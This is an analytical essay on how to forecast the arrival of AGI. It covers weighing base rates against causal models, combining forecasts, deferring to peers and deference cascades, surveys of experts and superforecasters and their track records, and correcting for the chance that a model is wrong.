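Forecasters with strong records have disagreed sharply about AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a tournament in which superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy, estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. In October 2022 they put the chance at about 1% by 2030 and 21% by 2050. Less than three months later, eight Samotsvety forecasters gave AGI, defined by a demanding Turing test, an average of 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. The difference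 in definitions is hardly enough to explain the thirtyfold gap for 2030. The superforecasters also made predictions about the growth of training compute that soon proved wrong. So a good record on short-term questions doesn't settle how much weight to give base rates for AI.

One way to keep the outside view useful is to apply it to a different quantity, as Kahneman and Tversky advised. The arrival of AGI has no reference class, but forecasts of it from models and trends form a small one. Moravec's date was too early, Cotra's was too late, and the median of the *AI 2027* time-horizon model moved by more than two years after outsiders checked the code. There are only three cases and the errors run in both directions, so they are a reason to widen a model's distribution but not to shift it later.

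### The case for the inside view

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo quotes someone who argued that because no one has ever seen an AGI takeoff, any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because base rates would be far more useful if we had seen many takeoffs.

Yudkowsky argues similarly in *The Outside View's Domain*, a mock dialogue, that if people can't agree on what a new thing resembles, any base rate they choose is likely to mislead them. Plato reasons that death is like sleep, and since waking follows sleeping, the dead must live again. When his opponent says that death and sleep are different things, Plato accuses him of special pleading and compares him to a software manager who insists that this project won't be late. The opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which stays out once it burns out. Kahneman's textbook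 project, by contrast, did resemble other textbook projects, so their delays were informative.

For such cases, Yudkowsky recommends reasoning about the mechanism, while expecting much more uncertainty than we would have when using a base rate for a familiar task. People who disagree about a mechanism can at least look for evidence that would settle the question, but it is hard to see what they could check if they have chosen different reference classes.

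Yudkowsky gives Plato one good reply, which is that we trust engineers' calculations about a new kind of bridge because they have been right many times before. Causal models of AI have no comparable record. Yudkowsky also recommends only a "weak" inside view, which supports loose conclusions where the considerations strongly favor one side. This advice is little help to someone whose model dates the Automated Coder to the nearest month, and it is consistent with his criticism of Cotra's model.

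Hanson draws the opposite lesson from the same difficulty. He argues that new theories are easy to invent, so we should test them on things we know well and rely on ideas that have already proved useful elsewhere when we consider unfamiliar matters. I think this objection was stronger when forecasters had to reason about machines that nobody had built. Today they can compare a model's predictions about coding uplift or revenue with new data every few months.

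Muehlhauser (2013) says in *Model Combination and Adjustment* that an outside view works best when the past cases have a similar causal structure to the one you are predicting, while an inside view works best when you understand the causes well and know of few similar cases.

Muehlhauser's main example is the speed of individual computer processors, which had risen for decades through several generations of hardware. Extrapolating that record would have predicted further increases, but the trend broke in 2004. Processor speed had been rising faster than the energy used per computation was falling, so heat was going to become a problem by about 2005.

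This example is less clear-cut than it looks, because people can understand why a trend will end and still plan as though it will continue. In the comments on *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a researcher who had reviewed the chip industry's forecasts reported that engineers had identified the main obstacles well in advance and got the timing about right. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted outright that the trend would end, and the industry's published targets stayed far too optimistic until 2007.

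Muehlhauser recommends combining several reference classes, weighted by relevance, and then adjusting the result for what you know about the case. For example, online reviews, a friend's opinion and your usual tastes might all favor a certain Thai restaurant. But if you have just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, you should change your plan despite the good reviews. The adjustment is safe because you understand how the fruit works and the reviews don't reflect its effect. In AI forecasting, the closest parallel is METR's estimate that AI has roughly doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, although the evidence for it is much less certain.

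You can calculate how strong the evidence must be to override a base rate. Convert the base rate to odds, and multiply by how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives within ten years than if it doesn't. The columns here start from Davidson's lowest, central and highest first-trial probabilities for research goals:

| Evidence is more likely by a factor of | Starting from 0.3% | Starting from 2.6% | Starting from 7.8% |
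|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 21% | 46% |
| 100 | 25% | 73% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 96% | 99% |

When the evidence is weak, your choice of reference class largely determines the answer. But evidence that is a thousand times as likely on one hypothesis as on the other outweighs even a very skeptical prior.

A causal model's output is usually weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose models like yours would give an early date 90% of the time if AGI were near, and 30% if it weren't. An early date then multiplies the odds that AGI is near by 3, which raises a probability of 2.6% only to 7.5%. Observations that would be strange if AGI were decades away, such as AI writing most of the leading companies' code, can justify much larger factors.

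When you combine the views this way, the base rate is your starting point, so it needs no separate weight. Averaging the result with the base rate afterwards would count the base rate twice.

### Letting predictability set the weight

The correction that Kahneman and Tversky applied to the publisher's sales forecast replaces the choice between views with a question about accuracy:

adjusted estimate = class mean + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class mean).

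Here *r* is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. The forecast equals the class mean when *r* is 0 and the intuitive estimate when *r* is 1. The publisher expected to pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which gives an *r* of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, a rough substitute for the correlation.

To apply the formula to AGI, suppose your inside view gives a median wait of five years. Davidson's formula, with its central input, has a median wait of 369 years from 2026 and an infinite mean. The logarithm of the wait does have a mean, which corresponds to 369 years, so you can apply the correction to logarithms:

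adjusted wait = 369 × (5/369)^*r*.

Kahneman and Tversky also explain how to adjust the uncertainty. Under standard assumptions, the interval for a single case is √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the interval for the class. Applying that to the logarithms as well gives:

| *r* | Median wait | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 369 years | 41 to 3,300 years |
| 0.3 | 100 years | 12 to 830 years |
| 0.6 | 28 years | 5 to 160 years |
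| 0.9 | 8 years | 3 to 20 years |

The answer depends almost entirely on *r*, and no one knows its value. Weather forecasters can find theirs because they predict tomorrow's temperature every day and soon learn the result. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that people without such records place their problem on a scale from stock prices, which are very hard to predict, to temperatures, which are easy, but it isn't obvious where AGI belongs on that scale. You could test how often you correctly guess which of two AI benchmarks a model will solve first, but that would only measure your skill at forecasting a year or two ahead. People tend to overestimate *r* because outcomes look predictable in hindsight and successful hunches are easy to remember.

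Kahneman and Tversky had not tested the procedure systematically. It also assumes that your intuitive estimate has not been adjusted for uncertainty, so if you have already moved your date later to be safe, the formula would correct it a second time.

I think the formula's reasoning is more useful than its output. What you know about today's AI should predict the next three years much better than the next thirty, so the inside view should get more weight for near dates than for distant ones, instead of one weight for the whole curve.

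### Why equal weights are hard to beat

If several forecasting methods have track records, you can calculate the best weights from their past errors. For two unbiased methods with typical errors of σ₁ and σ₂, and a correlation of *c* between their errors, the weight on the first should be

(σ₂² − *c*σ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*c*σ₁σ₂).

Suppose two methods have typical errors of 10 and 20 years. If the errors are independent, the better method gets a weight of 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the better method gets a weight of 1 and the other adds nothing. If the correlation is 0.8, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The best weights therefore depend heavily on the correlation, which is hard to estimate from a short record.

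In practice, the calculated weights often do worse than a simple average, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that this happens repeatedly in both real data and simulations. The usual explanation is estimation error, and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes work showing that estimated weights can be further from the true best weights than equal weights are. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) puts more emphasis on errors in the forecasting models themselves, which can easily have a larger effect than changing the weights. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes a study that found "only a very modest case" for anything other than equal weights.

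Fitted weights can work when there is enough data. In the M4 forecasting competition, which had 100,000 data series, the runner-up used 42 features of each series to decide how to weight nine standard models. The 2022 review recommends the simple average when histories are short or the process being forecast may change, and both conditions apply to AGI.

Climate projection is a closer parallel, because climate scientists can't wait decades to find out which model was right. In *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) drew on seasonal forecasts, which can be checked, and found that weighting improved them only when the best weights were accurately known. In a simple model of climate change, wrong weights could lose more information than the best weights gained.

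The two methods with typical errors of 10 and 20 years show why. If they are independent, equal weights give a typical error of 11.2 years. The best weights cut this by 20%, to 8.9 years. Swapping the best weights, so that the less accurate method gets the larger one, gives an error of 16.1 years, 44% more than equal weights.

Some climate scientists still object to equal weighting. Knutti et al. (2017) agree that turning a model's past performance into a weight is partly subjective, but they propose a scheme that does so and also accounts for models that duplicate each other. They argue that equal weighting makes no sense for some questions, such as the future of Arctic sea ice.

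For AI timelines, you also have to decide what to weight equally. Weighting the five models in Epoch AI's review equally gives a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Splitting the weight equally between inside and outside views, and then among the models of each kind, gives 22.5%. Using only the two models that Epoch's staff ranked highest gives 29%. Adding another model that resembles Davidson's would lower the 20% figure without adding much information.

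Most of this research is about numbers such as growth or inflation, where people forecast the same thing repeatedly and errors cancel. Errors are much less likely to cancel when two radically different models forecast a single event. So the research supports equal weights as a starting point for methods that are really different and that you find about equally credible, but it doesn't support giving a method half the weight just because it has been published.

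### The weights people chose

Epoch AI's eight staff members weighted the same ten forecasts very differently, even though they could discuss them with colleagues. In Epoch AI's published table, the weights range from 0.14 to 0.83 for biological anchors and from 0.08 to 0.50 for semi-informative priors. The total weight on the three outside-view models ranges from 0.16 to 0.79. The researcher Ben Snodin gave the outside view 80%, about the same as the highest of those totals.

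How much the disagreement matters depends on the date. These are the forecasts from the two staff members who differed most about biological anchors, calculated from the published probabilities:

| Weight on biological anchors | TAI by 2030 | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 7% | 41% | 68% |
| 0.14 | 5% | 16% | 33% |

In 2023 the two staff members could have chosen very different weights and still agreed about 2030, because all the models gave that date a low probability. Today the views differ most about the near future. Davidson's formula gives AGI about a 0.3% chance in the next year, while Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028. Your choice of weights therefore affects decisions you have to make this year.

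Samotsvety's forecasters changed their weights. In September 2022 they gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years. By January 2023 their average median was 2041, which implies about 50% for the same period. Nearly the same people took part both times. Samotsvety explained that some members still gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors and Laplace's rule, but that the group had moved toward "more direct considerations", such as how AI would progress year by year and whether there would be a war over Taiwan. Members had also spent time using the latest AI systems. Their individual medians still ranged from 2034 to 2060.

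The move looks right in hindsight, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected in 2022. But the members had also become more familiar with the arguments, and Samotsvety acknowledged that the selection they heard might have been skewed.

Kokotajlo doesn't use a numerical weight. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, he wrote that a detailed model is appropriate only after you have considered simpler questions, such as whether AGI is possible at all and whether serious experts expect it. He had considered them and concluded that AGI within a decade was a serious possibility. He intuitively expected AC within five years, but the model's forecast was later. He mostly went with the model because he trusted no other single method more. He kept its median but widened the distribution in both directions, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. That is a reasonable way to use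 a model that you consider the best available but don't trust very much.

### Mistakes in setting weights

It helps to write down the weights, with reasons, before calculating the result, because it is easy to adjust them afterward to get the answer you expected. If one model gives 47% and another gives 11%, you can get any figure in between, and a forecaster who thinks 40% sounds right can easily find reasons to give the first model a weight of about 0.8. If the result seems absurd, you can treat that reaction as evidence and give it an explicit weight, as Kokotajlo did with his intuition about AC.

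Another mistake is to give a model extra weight because it is detailed. In one experiment, researchers asked some people for detailed plans of their Christmas shopping and then asked when they would finish. On average, they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who had made no such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so the detailed plans increased people's confidence but made their forecasts worse.

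Kahneman and Tversky found that people also trust evidence too much when it is consistent. Their subjects predicted about the same class standing for a student with a single B as for one with an A and a C, but they were much more confident in the prediction from the single B. A model that gives one consistent account of AI progress can cause the same overconfidence. Each extra part of a model deserves weight only if it has improved the model's predictions or corrected a known error.

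People also count someone else's inside view as an outside view. Suppose you put half your weight on your own causal model and half on an "outside view" made up of Metaculus and Cotra's personal forecast. Cotra's forecast came from a causal model that the Metaculus forecasters could also consult, so you may have put almost no weight on base rates. The label can also go out of date. Someone who used Samotsvety's forecast as a stand-in for base rates in September 2022 would have been using something quite different by January 2023.

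A causal model can also rely on an outside view. The AI Futures Project's model is causal, but its forecasters justify extrapolating the time-horizon trend partly by a rule of thumb that trends tend to last about as long as they already have. That rule is an outside view, similar to the one Davidson rejected for buildings. Before assigning weights, it helps to break each forecast into its inputs and identify which come from past cases and which from a theory of how AI develops.

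## How should other people's forecasts count?

Combining your base rates and models gives you an independent impression. Some people who are at least as well informed as you have impressions that differ from yours by decades. Philosophers call this peer disagreement, where a peer is someone as likely as you are to get the question right.

### The argument for meeting in the middle

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues for moving nearly all the way toward the others. Suppose Adam gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak and Beatrice gives 40%. They are equally good at judging trees, they have heard all of each other's arguments, and they still disagree. Oliver, who knows nothing except their two numbers and that they are peers, should say 60%. Over thousands of such trees, that would serve him better than siding with either of them. Adam knows everything Oliver knows,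 including that the mistake is as likely to be his as hers, so Adam should say 60% too. (Pooling the odds would give 62%, but the argument is the same.)

Adam's 80% already includes his reasons, so he would be counting them twice if he went a little above 60% because he can see how good they are.

The argument gets stronger with more peers. If ten people make independent errors of the same size, the error of their average is typically about a third of one person's. Lewis concludes that your own conviction should count for no more than one other peer's. If the others know much more than you, it should count for less, or even nothing.

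Lewis also has a good question for people who dismiss the experts as biased or bad at forecasting: "How are you better?" The superforecasters' record on AI is poor, as the figures below show, but most people who dismiss them have no record. If you think you have evidence the experts lack, you can publish it and see whether they change their forecasts.

The assumption that forecasters are independent is weak for AI timelines. As with one person's overlapping methods, a crowd of forecasters who share most of their evidence may be no more informative than two independent ones.

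### Who is a peer?

We can't assume that a machine-learning professor, a superforecaster and an engineer at Anthropic are peers, as we do with Adam and Beatrice in the example.

Lewis gives an example from the early 1940s. Asked whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming, explosives experts would generally have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To know which group to defer to, you had to see that the question was really about physics. It is just as hard to decide whether AGI is a question about machine learning, economics or what is going on inside a few companies, and deciding takes much of the thinking that deference was supposed to avoid. Lewis concedes that this starts to look like an inside view.

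Lewis suggests checking whether the groups have talked to each other, and who changed their minds. On AI, the groups with late dates have mostly moved earlier. The median date in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers went from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in late 2024, and Metaculus's forecast went from about 2070 to 2033 in six years. This is evidence in favour of the people who expected AI early, but it isn't decisive, because people also change their forecasts when they see others doing so. If you can predict that a group will move its date earlier again at the next survey, it makes sense to defer to the date you expect it to end up at.

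Some philosophers object to modesty in principle. Few philosophers accept a view as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently defer to the majority and give it up. Lewis exempts modesty from its own rule and admits that this is inelegant. According to Daoust's *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, many philosophers think it is incoherent not to regard your own standards as among the most reliable available. Daoust argues for an exception when people with limited abilities work together, as on a jury, and a community of forecasters seems very similar.

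### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord asks for less than Lewis does in an essay that Forethought published in March 2026. He says the experts' lasting disagreement should widen your distribution, but he doesn't tell you to adopt their average date. A narrow distribution implies that your peers almost never see more clearly than you do, "when that actually happens half the time". His own forecast for TAI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, with about a 20% chance that it arrives within five years. He adds that you could do a lot worse than a simple mixture of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil.

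Disagreement between forecasters widens a combined forecast, because the variance of a mixture is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance between their means. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that each of these two parts accounted for roughly half of the variation in the experts' answers, taking all the questions together. If the same holds for timelines, the mixture is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own forecast.

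Most of the width is already in the individual forecasts before you mix them, as Ord himself says. Kokotajlo's curve, described earlier, is one example, and each forecast in Epoch AI's 2023 review had an 80% interval of at least fifty years. Ord's argument therefore applies mainly to readers who remember an expert's median and forget the rest of the forecast, and less to the experts themselves. If some experts had already widened their curves because others disagreed with them, mixing those curves counts the disagreement twice.

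A wide curve also needs a centre, and disagreement among forecasters doesn't supply one. Shortly after Ord's essay came out, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. You could accept everything Ord says about width whether or not you shift your own median in response.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord that deferring to other experts barely lengthened his timelines. He gave about a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Deference made his distribution a bit wider and his median somewhat later, but it also raised his probability for very early dates. A mixture should do this if some of the people you respect have more extreme views than you. People who cite humility as a reason to expect AI later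 are usually deferring only to those with longer timelines.

Ord also warns politicians against using a wide distribution to justify picking the year they like. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as though it won't.

### What each group forecasts

The median forecasts of groups you might defer to range from the early 2030s to the end of the century. Part of that spread comes from differences in the questions.

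The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if that happened, a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 if it happened.

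The experts' dates are conditional on the event happening. Multiplying by its 80% probability gives them roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their unconditional median is around 2057. The question also asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it starts to exist. titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, had earlier found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute presented a question with this kind of framing, and the institute revised both its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

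The same panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9, comparable to agriculture, and 11% to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. The combined 35% by 2040 is closer to the definition of TAI than the AGI question is, and it is much higher than the 20% by 2039. A summary that gives only the experts' 2050 date omits this higher estimate.

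The latest AI Impacts survey, the largest survey of AI researchers, came out in September 2026 but took place in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance to the automation of every occupation by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so a coherent forecaster shouldn't have a 56-year gap between the two dates. The survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large.

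The survey's organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. The leading AI companies publish less and less at those venues, so the sample probably has too few of the people closest to the most capable systems.

A survey's result also depends on how its organisers combine the answers. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers and averages the curves, which is a linear pool. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of the median. For full automation, the range from the 2023 data was a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

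| Group | Asked | Milestone | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
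| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI | 2032–2037 for the middle half |

The Metaculus figure comes from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), which also gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. The article gets the 2023 researcher survey's median wrong by seven years, so its other numbers may also be unreliable. Metaculus users are volunteers who choose which questions to answer, and people who find AI exciting are more likely to answer questions about it.

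The safety leaders are 59 people who attended or were invited to the 2026 Summit on Existential Security and let the organisers publish their answers. They agree much more closely than the researchers surveyed in 2023, where the middle half of the medians for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. But people often go into AI safety because they expect powerful AI soon, and they then read the same arguments and talk to each other. A five-year spread among them is therefore weaker evidence than the same spread among people who formed their views independently.

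Company leaders tend to give the earliest dates. TechBullion cites Amodei as saying that AGI could come by 2027 and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as giving it about a 50% chance by 2030. These leaders see unreleased models that hardly anyone else sees, but their forecasts also help them raise money.

Differences in how people define AGI can outweigh all of these considerations. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 survey in which Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% said it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Even so, 52% of the sample thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Someone who thinks AGI has already arrived and someone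 who is waiting for AGI as the panel defines it may agree on all the facts.

### How good is each group's record?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in which superforecasters gave AGI about a 1% chance by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that had since resolved. These are the probabilities that each group gave to the AI progress that then happened:

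| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because they can all be explained by language models improving faster than people expected. Multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence. A factor of about 3, the typical ratio for one question, is more sensible. If you started with equal weights, that would move you to about 75% on the experts and 25% on the superforecasters.

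That adjustment applies only to questions about AI abilities. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology, so forecasters don't always expect too little change. Individuals in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views about extinction risk, so you can't use it to decide whose long-run views to trust.

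Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. On the 2026 panel, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or more by 2030 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

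Todd, who sits on the panel, compared several groups' forecasts, and his own, with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders expected it slightly too soon. He found that you would have done well by taking whatever the leaders said would happen in six months and expecting it in six to eighteen months. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

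The leaders' forecasts of AGI itself look worse. Elon Musk predicted it for 2025 and then for 2026. Todd's rule of thumb comes from near-term forecasts, so it is little help in judging a leader's date for AGI.

The safety community has no comparable scorecard. In a 2017 exercise, eight staff members at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median dates for AGI that ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034. That is far closer to most current forecasts than 2061, the date AI researchers had given a year earlier. But AGI hasn't arrived, so this only shows that others have moved toward the institute's view.

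The slower groups were right about the economic effects so far. Most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there haven't been any. TAI is defined by its effects on the world, so the panel's caution deserves more weight in forecasting TAI than in forecasting what AI will be able to do next year. It is sensible to rely mostly on trends and people close to the technology for abilities over the next few years, and to use the panels and surveys to shape the later part of the curve.

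### When everyone has already deferred

In June 2026 Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, set out his forecast in *My AI Opinions* on his blog, *Astral Codex Ten*. He gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project. Where its members disagree, he favors Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. He tends to agree with Lifland in conversation, and he can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that shortages of computing power won't slow algorithmic progress. He also admits to having "cowardly Outside View reasons". He assigns 25% probability to dates after 2045 or never, partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly because some smart people expect AI to behave like an ordinary technology.

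Alexander's forecast is a good one to copy in form because he says whom he defers to, why he prefers one of them, and why he includes a late tail. But anyone who averages Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander as three separate opinions counts Lifland nearly twice, since Alexander largely defers to him. The inputs overlap too, because Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time for coding uplift partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

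Forecasters call it a deference cascade when people average their own views with announced forecasts that already defer to others. Lewis describes how one starts. Adam privately thinks 80%, and everyone else privately thinks 40%. Beatrice hears Adam's number, averages it with her own and announces 60%. Charlie averages Adam's 80%, Beatrice's 60% and his own 40%, and also announces 60%. Everyone who joins after him and does the same gets 60% too, so the consensus moves further from the average private view as the group grows. After ten people, a newcomer sees nine forecasts of 60%, although the average of the ten private views is 44%. Adam's opinion has set the consensus.

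A commenter on the forum version of *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a gentler case, in which people guess a cow's weight in turn, each combining what they see with the crowd's average so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the right answer. You can calculate that if the first person guesses unaided and everyone after that gives the crowd's average half the weight, the average of 100 guesses is about as accurate as the average of 42 independent ones. If they give it 80% of the weight, that number falls to about 5.

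Each person in that crowd is being reasonable, since deferring usually improves an individual guess, but announcing the adjusted guess causes trouble. Deference also discourages independent work, because someone who plans to adopt the consensus has little reason to build a model. Lewis recommends publishing your independent impression, so that others can use it, and usually keeping your all-things-considered forecast for your own decisions.

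Greenblatt usually states probabilities close to the view he held before deferring to others, to avoid information cascades. He also says it is hard to separate his own view from deference, because his views come from talking to many different people. This problem has no clean solution, because anyone informed enough for their independent view to be useful has already been partly influenced by other people's views.

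If a forecaster tells you how much they deferred, you can undo it. Someone who puts a weight *d* on a crowd forecast *c* and announces *p* has a private view of

(*p* − *d* × *c*) / (1 − *d*).

If a forecaster announces 40% for some year after giving half the weight to a crowd at 30%, their own view is (40% − 15%)/0.5, or 50%, and that is the figure to put in your pool. Most forecasters don't say how much weight they gave to other people's views, so the best you can do is treat people who cite each other as one source. Forecasters whose readers will act on the number without pooling it should publish and label both their own view and their all-things-considered forecast, because those readers need the second.

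## How do forecasters allow for what their models omit?

Any forecast depends on arguments that may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to allow for this. The paper is about catastrophic risks, such as the chance that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth, but its reasoning applies to any forecast that comes from a model.

### The chance that the model is wrong

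A safety report that puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion gives you the risk only if its argument is sound. The risk you actually face is

P(event) = P(sound) × P(event if sound) + P(unsound) × P(event if unsound).

Suppose one argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when an argument is flawed. The total chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

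Small probabilities need this correction most. Ord and colleagues note that a slight chance of error hardly matters if the estimate is already around 10%. Timeline models seldom produce one-in-a-billion figures, but they are much more likely to be unsound than a physics argument is. For example, the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance to the recent speed-up at Anthropic. To use invented numbers, someone who thought the model had a 20% chance of being unsound, and gave the speed-up a 30% chance in that case, would have estimated 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 9%.

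To estimate P(sound), Ord and colleagues look separately at the theory, the model and the calculation:

- Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating, so his theory was inadequate.
- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb was two to four times as powerful as they predicted.
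- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

If you are 95% confident in the theory, 90% confident in the model given the theory, and 95% confident in the calculation, the probability that all three are sound is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 81%.

Even short programs can contain mistakes that change a forecast. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) describes the code behind *AI 2027* as only about 300 lines long. Ord and colleagues suggest one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess. If each line counts as one calculation, 300 lines have a 26% chance of containing at least one mistake. The code did contain one, the interpolation bug that shifted the median by about nine months.

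P(event if unsound) is harder to estimate. It should be the forecast you would make if you had never seen the model. It isn't zero, because a flaw in an argument for early AI doesn't show that AI will be late. You could estimate it from base rates or other people's forecasts, but if you have already pooled those with the model, this counts them twice.

### What the August 2026 forecasters did

In the August update by Lifland and colleagues, each of the three forecasters ran the model with their own inputs and then corrected its Automated Coder (AC) result.

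Lifland lengthened his forecast, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes. He also thought the model might be too optimistic in assuming that training data improve in step with algorithms. He guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a bit, at least where AI-generated data can't fully replace real data. He made a smaller correction than he had for the *AI 2027* model, because the new model was better tested.

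Halstead thought the model was too confident, and cut its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60% and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. Halstead had two reasons to expect an earlier date than the model did. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable results, and the model's input data were eight months old, since when Halstead had come to expect more spending on AI. But AI's unreliable reasoning and poor alignment might hold back automation more than its technical skill did, and unknown factors seemed to make a later date more likely.

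You can reproduce Halstead's cut with the model-error formula, although Halstead didn't use it. An 80% chance that the model is sound, with a fallback forecast of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035, gives

- 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% by January 2030
- 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% by January 2035.

Other combinations give the same result:

| Trust in the model | Fallback by January 2030 | Fallback by January 2035 |
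|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% |
| 67% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |

The top row is the limiting case. If you think the model is more than 86% likely to be sound, your forecast for 2030 stays above 60% even with a fallback of zero. So a cut to 60%, which looks modest, implies at least a 14% chance that the model is unsound, and probably more, since few people would give AC no chance by 2030.

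Kokotajlo based his one-month correction on the comparison with the *AI 2027* scenario described earlier, but that comparison is less precise than a one-month change implies. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, AC would arrive around the end of 2027, about four months later than at 75%.

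### Shifting and widening

Shifting a forecast moves every date by the same amount, while widening it moves the early and late dates apart and leaves the median unchanged.

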